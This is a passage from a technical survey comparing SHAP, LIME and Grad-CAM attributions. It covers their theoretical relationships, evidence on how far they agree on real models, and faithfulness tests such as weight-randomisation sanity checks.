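An interaction score can tell the two networks apart. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, trace the idea to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. For two units i and j and a coalition S of the others, Owen's measure averages

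v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

For patches 1 and 2 in the all-three network, this quantity is 1 when patch 3 is present and 0 when it is absent, so the equal-weight average is +1/2. In the any-one network, it is 0 when patch 3 is present and −1 when it is absent, so the average is −1/2. A positive value means that both patches are needed, and a negative value means that either can replace the other.

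### LIME at a very wide bandwidth

As the bandwidth grows, the weight of every perturbed copy approaches 1, so LIME becomes an ordinary regression over all 16 coalitions of the four patches. Hammer and Holzman showed in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992) that the coefficients of the best linear fit of this kind are the Banzhaf values. They note that engineers who studied switching circuits had an essentially equivalent result in the 1960s.

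The proof uses the residual, which is the network's output minus the surrogate's prediction. In the best fit, changing the constant cannot reduce the squared error, so the residuals average zero over all coalitions. Changing patch i's coefficient cannot reduce the error either. That coefficient affects only the copies in which patch i is visible, so the residuals average zero over those copies too, and therefore also over the copies in which patch i is hidden.

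The surrogate's average output therefore equals the network's, both when patch i is visible and when it is hidden. The coefficient wᵢ is the difference between the surrogate's visible and hidden averages, so it also equals that difference for the network. The network's difference is patch i's marginal contribution averaged equally over all coalitions of the other patches, which is the Banzhaf value.

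### LIME at a very narrow bandwidth

As the bandwidth shrinks, all altered copies lose weight, but copies with more hidden patches lose it much faster. With four patches and a bandwidth of 0.05, the library's kernel gives a copy with one hidden patch a weight of about 0.03. The weight of a copy with two hidden patches is almost 800,000 times smaller.

In the limit, only five copies matter, namely the original and the four copies with one patch hidden. The surrogate has five numbers to set, four coefficients and a constant, so it can match all five outputs exactly. Subtracting its prediction without patch i from its prediction for the original leaves

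wᵢ = v(N) − v(N∖{i}),

which is the leave-one-out effect. The same argument works for any number of units.

Narrow-bandwidth LIME gives the same scores as Grad-CAM on the all-three and any-one networks, while wide-bandwidth LIME behaves like SHAP. The match with Grad-CAM is partly a coincidence, because removing one cell of the all-three network takes the total from 3 to 2, exactly where ReLU begins to flatten the output. With a threshold of 2.5, the output and the leave-one-out effect would both be 0.5, but the slope, and so Grad-CAM's score, would still be 1.

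In practice, LIME software rarely gets close to this limit. At small bandwidths the ridge penalty outweighs the data, and because the sampling hides each superpixel with probability one half, it almost never hides just one.

### Between the two limits

Marichal and Mathonet's results connect the two limits. In their regressions, each unit is present independently with probability p, and the fit weights each coalition by its probability. A unit's coefficient is then its average marginal contribution when every other unit is present with probability p.

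In the all-three network, patch 1 contributes only when the other two patches are present, so its coefficient is p². In the any-one network, it contributes only when both are absent, so its coefficient is (1 − p)². At p = 1/2, both coefficients equal 1/4, the Banzhaf value. At p = 0.9, they are 0.81 and 0.01, and as p approaches 1, they approach the leave-one-out effects of 1 and 0.

SHAP corresponds to an average over all values of p between 0 and 1, and over that range p² and (1 − p)² both average 1/3. Marichal and Mathonet describe both the Shapley and the Banzhaf versions of their index as centres of mass of this family. For an image, a SHAP score averages a patch's effect over every degree of covering, from an almost blank picture to an almost complete one, while wide-bandwidth LIME measures the effect in pictures that are about half covered.

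### Kernel weights compared

KernelSHAP and LIME can use the same perturbed copies in the same kind of regression. For the four-patch image, their kernels assign these weights:

| Patches visible | Number of coalitions | Shapley kernel, weight of each | LIME default, weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
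| 4 | 1 | Infinite | 1 |

The Shapley kernel is symmetric, but LIME's default kernel gives a copy with three visible patches more than six times the weight of a copy with one. LIME at its default bandwidth can therefore distinguish the two mirror-image networks, scoring each patch 0.45 in the all-three network and 0.06 in the other. The all-three network scores higher because its patches make a difference only in copies with more patches visible, which the kernel weights more heavily.

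With its default kernel, LIME also gives patch 4 a small score of 0.02 or −0.01, although hiding patch 4 doesn't change the network's output. The kernel weights each copy by its number of visible patches, so in the weighted data the visibility of one patch is correlated with that of the others. The surrogate can then reduce some of its error on the useful patches by giving patch 4 a nonzero weight.

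The contrast between 0.45 and 0.06 would mostly disappear on an ordinary photograph. Suppose the image has 60 superpixels and the network again needs either all three of a particular set or any one of them. At the default bandwidth, Garreau and Mardaoui's formulas give each useful superpixel a score of about 0.26 in the all-three network and 0.24 in the any-one network. The scores are close because nearly all copies are about half covered. With a realistic number of superpixels, default LIME is therefore much closer to the Banzhaf value than to the leave-one-out effect, at least for a network of this kind.

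KernelSHAP also forces its surrogate to match the network on the empty and full coalitions. That rule alone would not produce Shapley values. Hammer and Holzman added the same requirement to the equal-weight regression and found that every coefficient shifts by the same amount. In the all-three network, the Banzhaf values add up to 3/4, so each of the four patches gains 1/16 to bring the total to 1. The three useful patches then get 5/16 each, and patch 4 gets 1/16 even though it has no effect on the output.

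The Shapley kernel's weights remove this error. Hammer and Holzman quote a 1985 theorem by Charnes and colleagues that a weighted regression with a fixed total yields the Shapley value. Game theorists therefore had KernelSHAP's central idea more than 30 years before the SHAP paper.

### Attribution as local approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the comparison to methods that use gradients. They argue that eight attribution methods all do the same thing, which is to approximate the model with a linear function near the input. They write this as

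g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z.

Here f is the model, x₀ is the input and ξ is a random perturbation of it. The distribution Z, called the neighbourhood, determines which perturbations are included and how much weight each gets. G is the set of linear functions. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g, and must be chosen so that its average is zero only if f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. For gradient methods, the loss compares the slopes of f and g instead of their outputs, so it ignores a constant difference between them.

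The table shows five of the eight methods, with the score each gives patch 1 when applied to the cells of the feature map.

| Method | Perturbation | What g has to match | All-three network | Any-one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Hide one unit | Change in output | 1 | 0 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | Hide random units, LIME's kernel | Output | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | Hide random units, Shapley kernel | Output | 1/3 | 1/3 |
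| Gradient × input | Shrink all units very slightly | Slopes | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Shrink all units by a random amount | Slopes | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The remaining three methods add random noise to the input. The plain gradient uses vanishingly small noise, SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds noise instead of hiding units.

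Integrated gradients matches SHAP on both networks, although it uses only gradients. It shrinks all the activations together, so their total falls from 3 to 0. The slope is 1 when the total is above 2 in the all-three network and when it is below 1 in the any-one network, which is a third of the path in each case. So Grad-CAM's map for the any-one network is blank because Grad-CAM measures gradients only at the original image, not because it uses gradients.

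Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. If a linear explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least d(f, G). This is the smallest worst-case error that any linear function could achieve over all inputs. The surrogates for the all-three network show what this means in practice:

| Useful patches visible | Network | SHAP | LIME, very wide | LIME, very narrow |
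|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Narrow-bandwidth LIME matches the network exactly on an intact or nearly intact image but is very inaccurate on a blank one. Wide-bandwidth LIME has the smallest squared error overall but predicts 0.5 for the image being explained. SHAP's surrogate is exact for the intact and blank images but poor for partly masked ones. No choice of coefficients avoids this trade-off, because every linear function is wrong by at least 1/3 on some coalition.

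Han and colleagues found a similar trade-off on real data. They trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy and explained 100 of its predictions. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly change the output if the ranking is right. When they replaced these features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

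*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the same account as a common basis for comparing attribution methods. That account clarifies why methods disagree, but it fits KernelSHAP less well than LIME. The Shapley kernel gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so it isn't a distribution we can sample from. Leaving out those two coalitions can make the scores wrong. If the all-three network had only its three useful patches, it would output 0 for every coalition except the full one, so a regression without the full coalition would score each patch zero.

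Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model whenever the model is linear, but this practical advice is also open to dispute. For continuous inputs, it favours the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which return the model's weights. LIME and KernelSHAP return each weight multiplied by the input value. If A₁ in the linear network were 2 instead of 1, both methods would score patch 1 at 6, although its weight would still be 3. But a rejected loan applicant wants to know how much their actual debts counted, which the multiplied score measures better.

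### Does Grad-CAM fit?

Han and colleagues do not count Grad-CAM as a local approximation in their sense. They group it with methods "known to produce attributions that are independent of the model", citing work by Srinivas and Fleuret on the gradients of class scores. Taken literally, that description is too strong. The all-three and any-one networks have identical feature maps, but Grad-CAM gives one a map of (1, 1, 1, 0) and the other a blank map, so its result depends on the model.

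A better reason to exclude Grad-CAM is its result on the linear network. A local approximation should recover a linear model exactly, but Grad-CAM returns 0.5 and 0.5 instead of the correct contributions, 3 and −1.

Even so, Grad-CAM comes close to fitting the account. If the linear function must use the same coefficient for every cell of a feature map, the coefficient with the smallest squared distance from the cells' slopes is their average, which is Grad-CAM's weight. Before ReLU, Grad-CAM is therefore gradient × input applied to the best linear approximation with that restriction. The restriction does no harm if the network treats all positions in a feature map alike, but the linear network gives its first two cells opposite weights. After ReLU, Grad-CAM no longer fits the account, because a map without negative values can't represent a negative contribution.

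### Conditions for exact agreement

SHAP and LIME agree at every bandwidth if the patches don't interact, as in the linear network. Each patch then contributes the same amount to every coalition, so the choice of weights has no effect. This agreement also requires that LIME's regression have no penalty and enough copies to determine all the coefficients.

At a very wide bandwidth, LIME agrees exactly with SHAP under a weaker condition, that no interaction involves more than two units. Hammer and Holzman write the output for any coalition as a sum of terms, each of which appears only when every unit in a certain group is present. For a group of k units, SHAP assigns each unit 1/k of the term, and wide-bandwidth LIME assigns each 1/2^(k−1). These shares are equal for k = 1 and k = 2, but for k = 3 they are 1/3 and 1/4. Narrow-bandwidth LIME assigns each unit the whole term, so it can differ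 from SHAP even when only two units interact.

Grad-CAM also matches SHAP and LIME only if the output is a linear function of the cells, with the same weight throughout each feature map. No cell can have a negative total, because ReLU would set it to zero. A network that computes y = 2 × the average of A meets these conditions. With A = (1, 1, 1, 0), its output is 1.5, every slope is 0.5, and all three methods return (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

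Networks that end in global average pooling and a linear layer have exactly this structure after their last feature maps. This is why Cai calls Grad-CAM and HiResCAM "optimal" at the layer before the pooling. But the methods agree when the inputs being hidden are cells of those maps, and SHAP and LIME normally hide pixels. In a real network, hiding one patch of the photograph changes many cells at once, and the layers before the last feature maps are far from linear, so Grad-CAM's map may differ from a SHAP or LIME explanation of the photograph even with pooling.

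## How far the three agree on real models

On trained networks, SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM usually agree more than chance, but far from completely. Published figures depend heavily on how agreement is measured, and some of the disagreement comes from random sampling or from comparing different models.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose SHAP and LIME explain the same loan decision:

| Column | SHAP | LIME |
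|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.30 | +0.12 |
| Debts | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Age | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| Savings | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Job | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Top-k agreement is the share of units that two explanations both place among their k largest scores, ignoring sign. Income and debts are the top two in both columns, so top-2 agreement is 100%. Age is third for SHAP and savings is third for LIME, so top-3 agreement is two-thirds. Sign agreement is the share of units whose two scores have the same sign, which is four out of five here.

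Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings and ranges from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). It is 0.8 if we rank the columns by the absolute value of their scores and 0.7 if we rank them from most positive to most negative. It counts every unit, including those with scores near zero, whose order may be arbitrary. None of these measures reflects that SHAP's score for income is 2.5 times LIME's.

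For images, researchers often keep only the highest-scoring part of each map, such as the top 25% of pixels. They compare these regions using the Jaccard index, usually called intersection over union (IoU) when applied to pixels. If two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.5 means two-thirds of each region overlaps the other. Two random regions that each cover a share p of the image have an expected IoU of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.14 for the top 25% and 0.03 for the top 5%. The same IoU is therefore further above chance at a stricter cut-off.

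The maps also need a common grid, because the three methods score units of different shapes and sizes. Researchers can enlarge every map to the image size or add up the pixel scores within larger regions, and this choice affects the result. Suppose a 16-pixel image is divided into four square blocks, and Grad-CAM highlights the top-left block. SHAP gives a score of 1 to two pixels in that block and to one pixel in each of two other blocks, and 0 to the rest. Comparing the maps pixel by pixel gives an IoU of 2/6, or 0.33. If we add up the SHAP scores in each block and keep the highest-scoring block, the IoU is 1.

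Adding up pixel scores can also make positive and negative scores cancel out. Because Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, the researcher must decide whether to compare them with only SHAP's positive scores or with the absolute values of all its scores.

### Comparisons on images

Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, measured the agreement between all three methods. They used a combination of six networks to tell two species of malaria parasite apart in blood smears. The pilot study covered 2,847 small crops from 250 images, although the paper doesn't state how many of the crops went into the agreement figures. The researchers averaged the Grad-CAM maps across networks, ran LIME with 100 perturbed copies, and ran DeepSHAP with 100 training crops as references. They compared the top 25% of pixels in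 each map:

| Pair | Mean IoU | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.54 | 0.48 |

These IoU values mean that two maps shared between 70% and 77% of their highlighted pixels. The values are far above the chance level of 0.14, but exceeding chance is easy here because each crop shows a single detected object, so any two methods that highlight the middle of the picture will overlap. A map that always highlighted the centre had an IoU of 0.41 with the box around the parasite.

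LIME and SHAP agreed least, although their formulas are the most closely related. In this study, they scored different units and used different references. LIME also used only 100 copies, a tenth of the library's default. With 60 superpixels, for example, its regression would have to estimate 61 numbers from 100 outputs. Bitew and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement may come from unstable explanations.

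Agreement can be much lower on ordinary photographs. The Grad-CAM paper compares its maps with occlusion maps, which show how much the class score changes when a patch is covered. Averaged over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. The paper presents this as evidence of faithfulness because Grad-CAM did better than the older methods, but a correlation of 0.254 between a gradient method and one that covers parts of the image is still weak.

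All these comparisons mix differences in units and references with differences in the scoring rules. Garreau and Mardaoui avoided this when they compared LIME with integrated gradients, because both explanations used the same superpixels, reference image and output. Integrated gradients is also closely related to GradientSHAP, so this is nearly a comparison of LIME with a SHAP estimator on equal terms. The full results show how the overlap of the top five superpixels changed from network to network:

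| Images | Layers in the network | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) | 1 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
| Full-size photographs | 88 | 0.43 |
| Full-size photographs | 121 | 0.42 |
| Full-size photographs | 159 | 0.35 |

On the small images, the overlap fell as the networks got deeper, even though the four-layer network had the most parameters. The largest drop, from 0.71 to 0.43, coincides with the change of dataset, so depth may not be the only cause. LIME's sampling noise also lowers the overlap by an unknown amount.

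Kuszewska and Charytanowicz (2026), in *Comparative analysis of interpretable artificial intelligence methods*, ran all three methods on handwritten characters, brain scans and X-rays of wheat grains. They scored each method separately and did not calculate the agreement between them, but their description of the wheat maps gives some idea of it. On a grain of one variety, Grad-CAM highlighted the left part, SHAP highlighted the outline, especially on the left, and LIME highlighted the central groove. On a grain of another, SHAP and LIME both highlighted the groove, while Grad-CAM's highlights spread beyond the grain. SHAP's map was therefore closest to Grad-CAM's for the first grain and to LIME's for the second.

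Kuszewska and Charytanowicz also trained a separate network on measurements of the wheat grains. The explanation for one grain gave the most weight to its circumference, asymmetry and groove length. They see a partial convergence with the image explanations. This is weak evidence, because the outline, asymmetry and groove are most of what is visible in a grain, so almost any heat map would match one of them.

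Other comparisons measure people's preferences. In *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020) trained a network to recognize 85 types of LEGO brick in photographs. They showed ten people LIME and Grad-CAM explanations for ten images and asked which one made them trust the system more. On average, 80% chose Grad-CAM. The participants did not know what the network had predicted, so they could not judge whether their trust was justified.

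The LEGO network was also weak. It got 84.7% of its present-or-absent decisions right, but each photograph showed at most ten of the 85 types, so always answering "absent" would have been right at least 88% of the time. The low figure is partly because training favoured finding bricks over avoiding false alarms. A preference for one explanation of such a network is weak evidence of how far the two methods agree, or of which one people would prefer for a better network.

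### SHAP and LIME on tables

In the simplest case in Kuszewska and Charytanowicz's study, a random forest on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, SHAP and LIME both gave the highest scores to petal width and petal length. But the dataset has only four features, so two random rankings would have the same top two one time in six.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compares SHAP and LIME in more detail. Its visual tool shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores for the same random forest side by side, averaged over ranges of each feature's values. In one case study, a forest of 200 trees predicted credit risk from 20 attributes, using a German dataset of 1,000 applicants. The researchers judged agreement by eye and did not calculate a measure of it.

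All three methods linked long loans, large loans and savings below 100 Deutschmarks to bad credit risk. They agreed less about age. TreeSHAP and LIME linked being very young to higher predicted risk and being middle-aged or older mostly to lower risk. KernelSHAP also linked being very young to higher risk, but it gave scores near zero to most other applicants' ages. It also gave a score near zero to having no checking account, which TreeSHAP and LIME linked to lower risk.

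In these cases, TreeSHAP was closer to LIME than to KernelSHAP, although both SHAP estimators approximate Shapley values. The two estimators may have used different references, and KernelSHAP may have had a large sampling error because the categories became many columns. Studies that compare "SHAP" with LIME without naming the estimator, as Kuszewska and Charytanowicz do, are therefore hard to interpret.

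In a second case study, on 2,148 weather events, the three methods showed the same general patterns and differed only in strength. But averages can hide disagreement about individual predictions. If SHAP gives a feature +0.1 for each of two rejected applicants and LIME gives it +0.3 for one and −0.1 for the other, both averages are +0.1, but the two methods explain each applicant's rejection differently.

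Researchers call such conflicts the disagreement problem. In interviews cited by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, Krishna and colleagues found that data scientists often come across disagreement between explanation methods but have no streamlined way to make sense of it.

### Repeated runs and different models

LIME's run-to-run noise lowers its measured agreement with everything else. If two runs of explanation A have a correlation of r_A and two runs of explanation B have a correlation of r_B, then a standard approximation is

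observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(r_A × r_B).

For example, if repeated runs of each explanation correlate at 0.5, an underlying correlation of 0.5 appears as only 0.25.

In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer to detect cancer, using a dataset of 1,190 lung scans. The networks' predicted probabilities correlated at about 0.99, but their LIME explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. All three explanations used the same superpixels and 1,000 perturbed copies. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reach nearly identical predictions through fundamentally different visual reasoning.

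The study doesn't fully support that conclusion. It doesn't report how well two LIME runs agree on the same network, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the networks and how much from sampling. The predictions were also less similar than you would expect from the 0.99 figure. ResNet50 was right on 98.6% of the test scans and the vision transformer on 93.8%, so their diagnoses must have differed on at least 4.8% of the scans.

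Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, provide the missing baseline for a different task, predicting how authentic people find AI-generated images. They took six pretrained networks, kept the convolutional layers fixed, and trained ten versions of the final layers for each network. They compared the ten versions' explanations on 138 images.

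| Method | Correlation between versions | IoU, strictest cut-off | IoU, loosest cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.78–0.99 | 0.41–0.81 | 0.58–0.89 |
| LIME | 0.76–0.88 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.50–0.63 |

Each range runs from the network with the least stable explanations to the one with the most stable. The scores also depend on the cut-off. In the table, the same Grad-CAM maps for DenseNet161 have an IoU of 0.41 for the top 5% of pixels and 0.58 for the top 25%. Grad-CAM's agreement is high partly because all ten versions used the same fixed convolutional layers. Re Depaolini and Hasson add that its smooth maps may also raise the IoU.

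LIME explanations for versions of one network that differed only in their final layers had an IoU of at most 0.63, even at the loosest cut-off. In the malaria study, explanations from different methods had IoU values between 0.54 and 0.63. The images and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but values in that range don't show that explanations from two methods differ more than LIME's own explanations do across versions of one network.

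Agreement between the six networks was much lower. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each network's ten Grad-CAM maps before comparing networks, which reduces noise, but the correlations were still mostly low to moderate. LIME's correlations were also low, and those of a third method, which masks square patches, were close to zero on average. LIME was fairly stable within each network, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the differences between networks.

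Some of these differences are probably real. People's ratings of authenticity were strongly correlated with their ratings of image quality (0.84), so a network could predict authenticity by detecting quality. The two VGG networks apparently did this, since their predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity once the researchers removed the influence of quality. Their Grad-CAM maps also differed from those of the other four networks, as expected if the networks rely on different features.

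An explanation method can therefore give different results for different models without being at fault. Even two models with identical outputs on real data can get opposite marginal SHAP scores, as in the duplicated-columns example. A hospital that replaces its network with an equally accurate one can't assume that the old explanations still apply. Re Depaolini and Hasson similarly conclude that, in psychology, a network that predicts people's judgements is only weak evidence about which parts of an image influenced those people.

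### What agreement is evidence of

Bitew and colleagues suggest that agreement between methods could identify predictions that a person should check. In their data, accuracy rose from 73.8% when no method supported the prediction to 81.0% with one, 84.4% with two and 89.5% with all three. Adding the number of supporting methods to the networks' confidence also made it slightly easier to separate correct predictions from errors. The AUROC, which is the probability that a correct prediction gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, rose from 0.812 to 0.836.

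In this study, a method supports a prediction if its highlighted region has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box that an annotator drew around the parasite. Two methods can therefore support the same prediction without agreeing with each other. One map could cover the left half of the box and the other the right half, without sharing any pixels. The measure also can't be used on a new blood smear unless someone has marked the parasite.

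The accuracy figures may be unreliable for other reasons too. About 60% of the crops came from images used to train the networks, and 412 crops contained no parasite, so it is unclear what region their maps should have matched. Bitew and colleagues also report results for the 60 test images alone, but the accuracy gaps for the two species, and their confidence intervals, are identical to those for all the crops, which would be very unlikely in two different samples.

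Re Depaolini and Hasson, however, found only weak, non-significant correlations between the consistency of an image's explanations across retrained versions of a model and the error of the predictions. They measured a different kind of consistency, but their result is a reason not to treat stable explanations as a sign of accurate predictions.

Agreement between methods makes some errors less likely. LIME's random noise has no effect on a Grad-CAM map, so a region that both highlight is less likely to be an accident of sampling. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues make this argument for patterns that appear in all three of their methods, but they stress that agreement doesn't show that a model is correct, fair or causally valid. For example, three methods could all correctly identify that a lender's model relies on a proxy for ethnicity, and the model would still be unfair.

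SHAP and LIME can also be wrong in the same way, because both test the model on unrealistic inputs, where it may behave strangely. If KernelSHAP used LIME's superpixels and default fill, both methods would give the cloudless sky in the earlier beach example a score of zero, purely because of the shared fill.

### Should users combine methods?

Using several methods can help because each can reveal something the others miss. Cian and colleagues recommend using LIME and Grad-CAM together. In their tests, Grad-CAM showed more clearly whether the network could tell individual bricks apart, while LIME can show which patches of similar pixels contributed to a prediction. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues treat disagreement between methods as a sign that a prediction needs closer inspection, for example because features interact or there is little data in that range. All three experts who tried their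 tool agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed that it explained why the model had made a prediction, and the other two were unsure.

Merging the explanations into one map is harder to justify. In the any-one network, for example, each useful patch scores 1/3 with SHAP and 0 with Grad-CAM. The average, 1/6, measures neither the patch's share of the output nor its effect when the other patches are visible. Rescaling the maps first doesn't help, because it removes the units that make a SHAP score meaningful.

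Keeping only the regions that every method highlights favours large, obvious objects and may remove a small feature that only one method can isolate. On the scanned documents, keeping only the regions shared by LIME's text-box and superpixel explanations would often have hidden the identification codes from someone looking for that kind of flaw.

A company that has to defend a decision could run all three methods and publish the explanation that looks most reasonable. Choosing the method in advance, or reporting all three results, would prevent this. Running all three also takes more computing time, which is a smaller concern for a single prediction but adds up over a large dataset. For handwritten characters, Kuszewska and Charytanowicz report 0.16 seconds for Grad-CAM, 15.7 for LIME and 24.2 for SHAP.

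When two explanations conflict, a user can often find out why by removing one difference between their setups at a time. Running LIME again with another random seed shows how much of the conflict could be noise. The user can then give LIME and KernelSHAP the same superpixels, the same fill for hidden superpixels and the same model output. If the scores still differ after enough samples, the most likely cause is that the superpixels interact, which the user can test by hiding the disputed ones separately and together.

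## Tests of whether an attribution reflects the model

Two attribution methods can agree and both be wrong about the model. To check an attribution's faithfulness, researchers have compared it with the known workings of a model, scrambled a network's weights to see whether the explanation changes, and removed the highlighted units to see whether the output falls. They have also shown explanations to people, which tests something other than faithfulness.

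### Models with known answers

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to inspect. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to separate positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each classifier to ten words per review. LIME then used 15,000 perturbed copies of each review to select the ten words it ranked as most important. On average, these lists contained more than 90% of the words the classifiers had used.

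A greedy method, which repeatedly removed the word with the largest effect, did badly on the decision trees because removing a single word often changed nothing. Leave-one-out effects have the same problem on the any-one network.

The 90% figure measures only whether the right words are on the list, not their order or the signs and sizes of their weights. Logistic regression also suits LIME because it is linear up to the final conversion to a probability. Researchers can't repeat this test on a deep network because nobody has a list of the features it uses.

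In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten misleading features to the data. Each appeared in 10% of the examples in one class and 20% in the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user distrusted any misleading feature in the explanations and chose the forest that relied on such features less. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. The simulated user recognized every misleading feature, which a real user may not.

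### Suppressor variables

Even when a model is fully known, researchers can disagree about the correct attribution. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and also records the weight of the clothes. A model predicts body weight by subtracting the weight of the clothes from the scale reading. The readings average 72 kg and the clothes average 2 kg. For a patient with a reading of 78 kg and clothes weighing 5 kg, the model predicts 73 kg, which is 3 kg above the average prediction. Marginal SHAP attributes +6 kg to the reading and −3 kg to the clothes.

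If heavy and light patients dress alike, the weight of their clothes alone carries no information about body weight. It helps only by removing noise from the scale reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Wilming et al. argued in 2022 that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Popular attribution methods systematically break this rule by giving importance to features with no such association. Clark et al. and Oliveira et al. extended this finding to non-linear models in 2024.

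Conditional expectations reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose body weight and clothing weight follow independent normal distributions with standard deviations of 10 kg and 1 kg. Knowing only the clothing weight leaves the expected output at 70 kg, so clothing weight contributes nothing if it is added first. It contributes about −2.9 if it is added after the reading. Its conditional SHAP score is the average of the two contributions, about −1.5.

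The score of −3 correctly describes the model, which subtracts the weight of the clothes. A score of zero would hide that. But a doctor looking for signs of low body weight might wrongly conclude from the −3 that heavy clothing is one. A benchmark that counts every suppressor score as an error therefore tests whether attributions find features related to the target, not whether they are faithful to the model. Suppressors often improve a model's predictions, so a high score for one doesn't indicate a faulty model.

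### Scrambled weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. At each stage, they compared the resulting map with the original. In a variant, they randomized each layer separately and left the others as trained. The networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

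When researchers scrambled a network's weights, Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did, however much of the network was scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so it fails the test too. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), both methods are essentially edge detectors.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, then trained networks to memorize more than 95% of them. These networks can't have learned what a zero looks like, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted much of the digit. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected.

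The verdict can depend on the similarity measure. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation stayed high for the absolute scores but fell to zero almost at once for the signed scores. Grad-CAM passed, but on Inception v3 its score on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, was close to those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep this index high even when the bright region moves.

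For SHAP, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepSHAP maps also change when the weights do. That experiment left out the usual multiplication by the difference between input and reference. Adebayo and colleagues had found that this kind of multiplication can preserve the outline of the input, so ordinary DeepSHAP maps may look less sensitive to the weights. Two LIME runs on the same network already differ, so a test of LIME would need to check that changing the weights alters the map more than rerunning LIME does.

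Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task biases the test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network and a trained one could both produce maps of the digit, even with a perfect explanation method. They designed tasks in which the two correct maps should differ:

- A network decided whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
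- One network named the digit in a picture that might also contain a rectangle or a circle, and another named the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- A network looked at pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and named the one from a chosen group of five classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

On these tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. It did as well as the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. They did not test Grad-CAM or Guided Grad-CAM, and their evidence consists mainly of example maps. Their result shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but it doesn't help someone who uses the method on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found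 almost no response.

The test is also easy to pass. If a program drew a random heat map, using the network's weights to seed its random number generator, the map would change completely whenever the weights did. The textbook therefore treats the test as a necessary condition for a good method.

### A region the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that provably ignores part of its input. They modified VGG-16 so that its last 14-by-14 feature maps fed directly into the first fully connected layer. They held that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of each map at zero while training the rest of the network on ImageNet.

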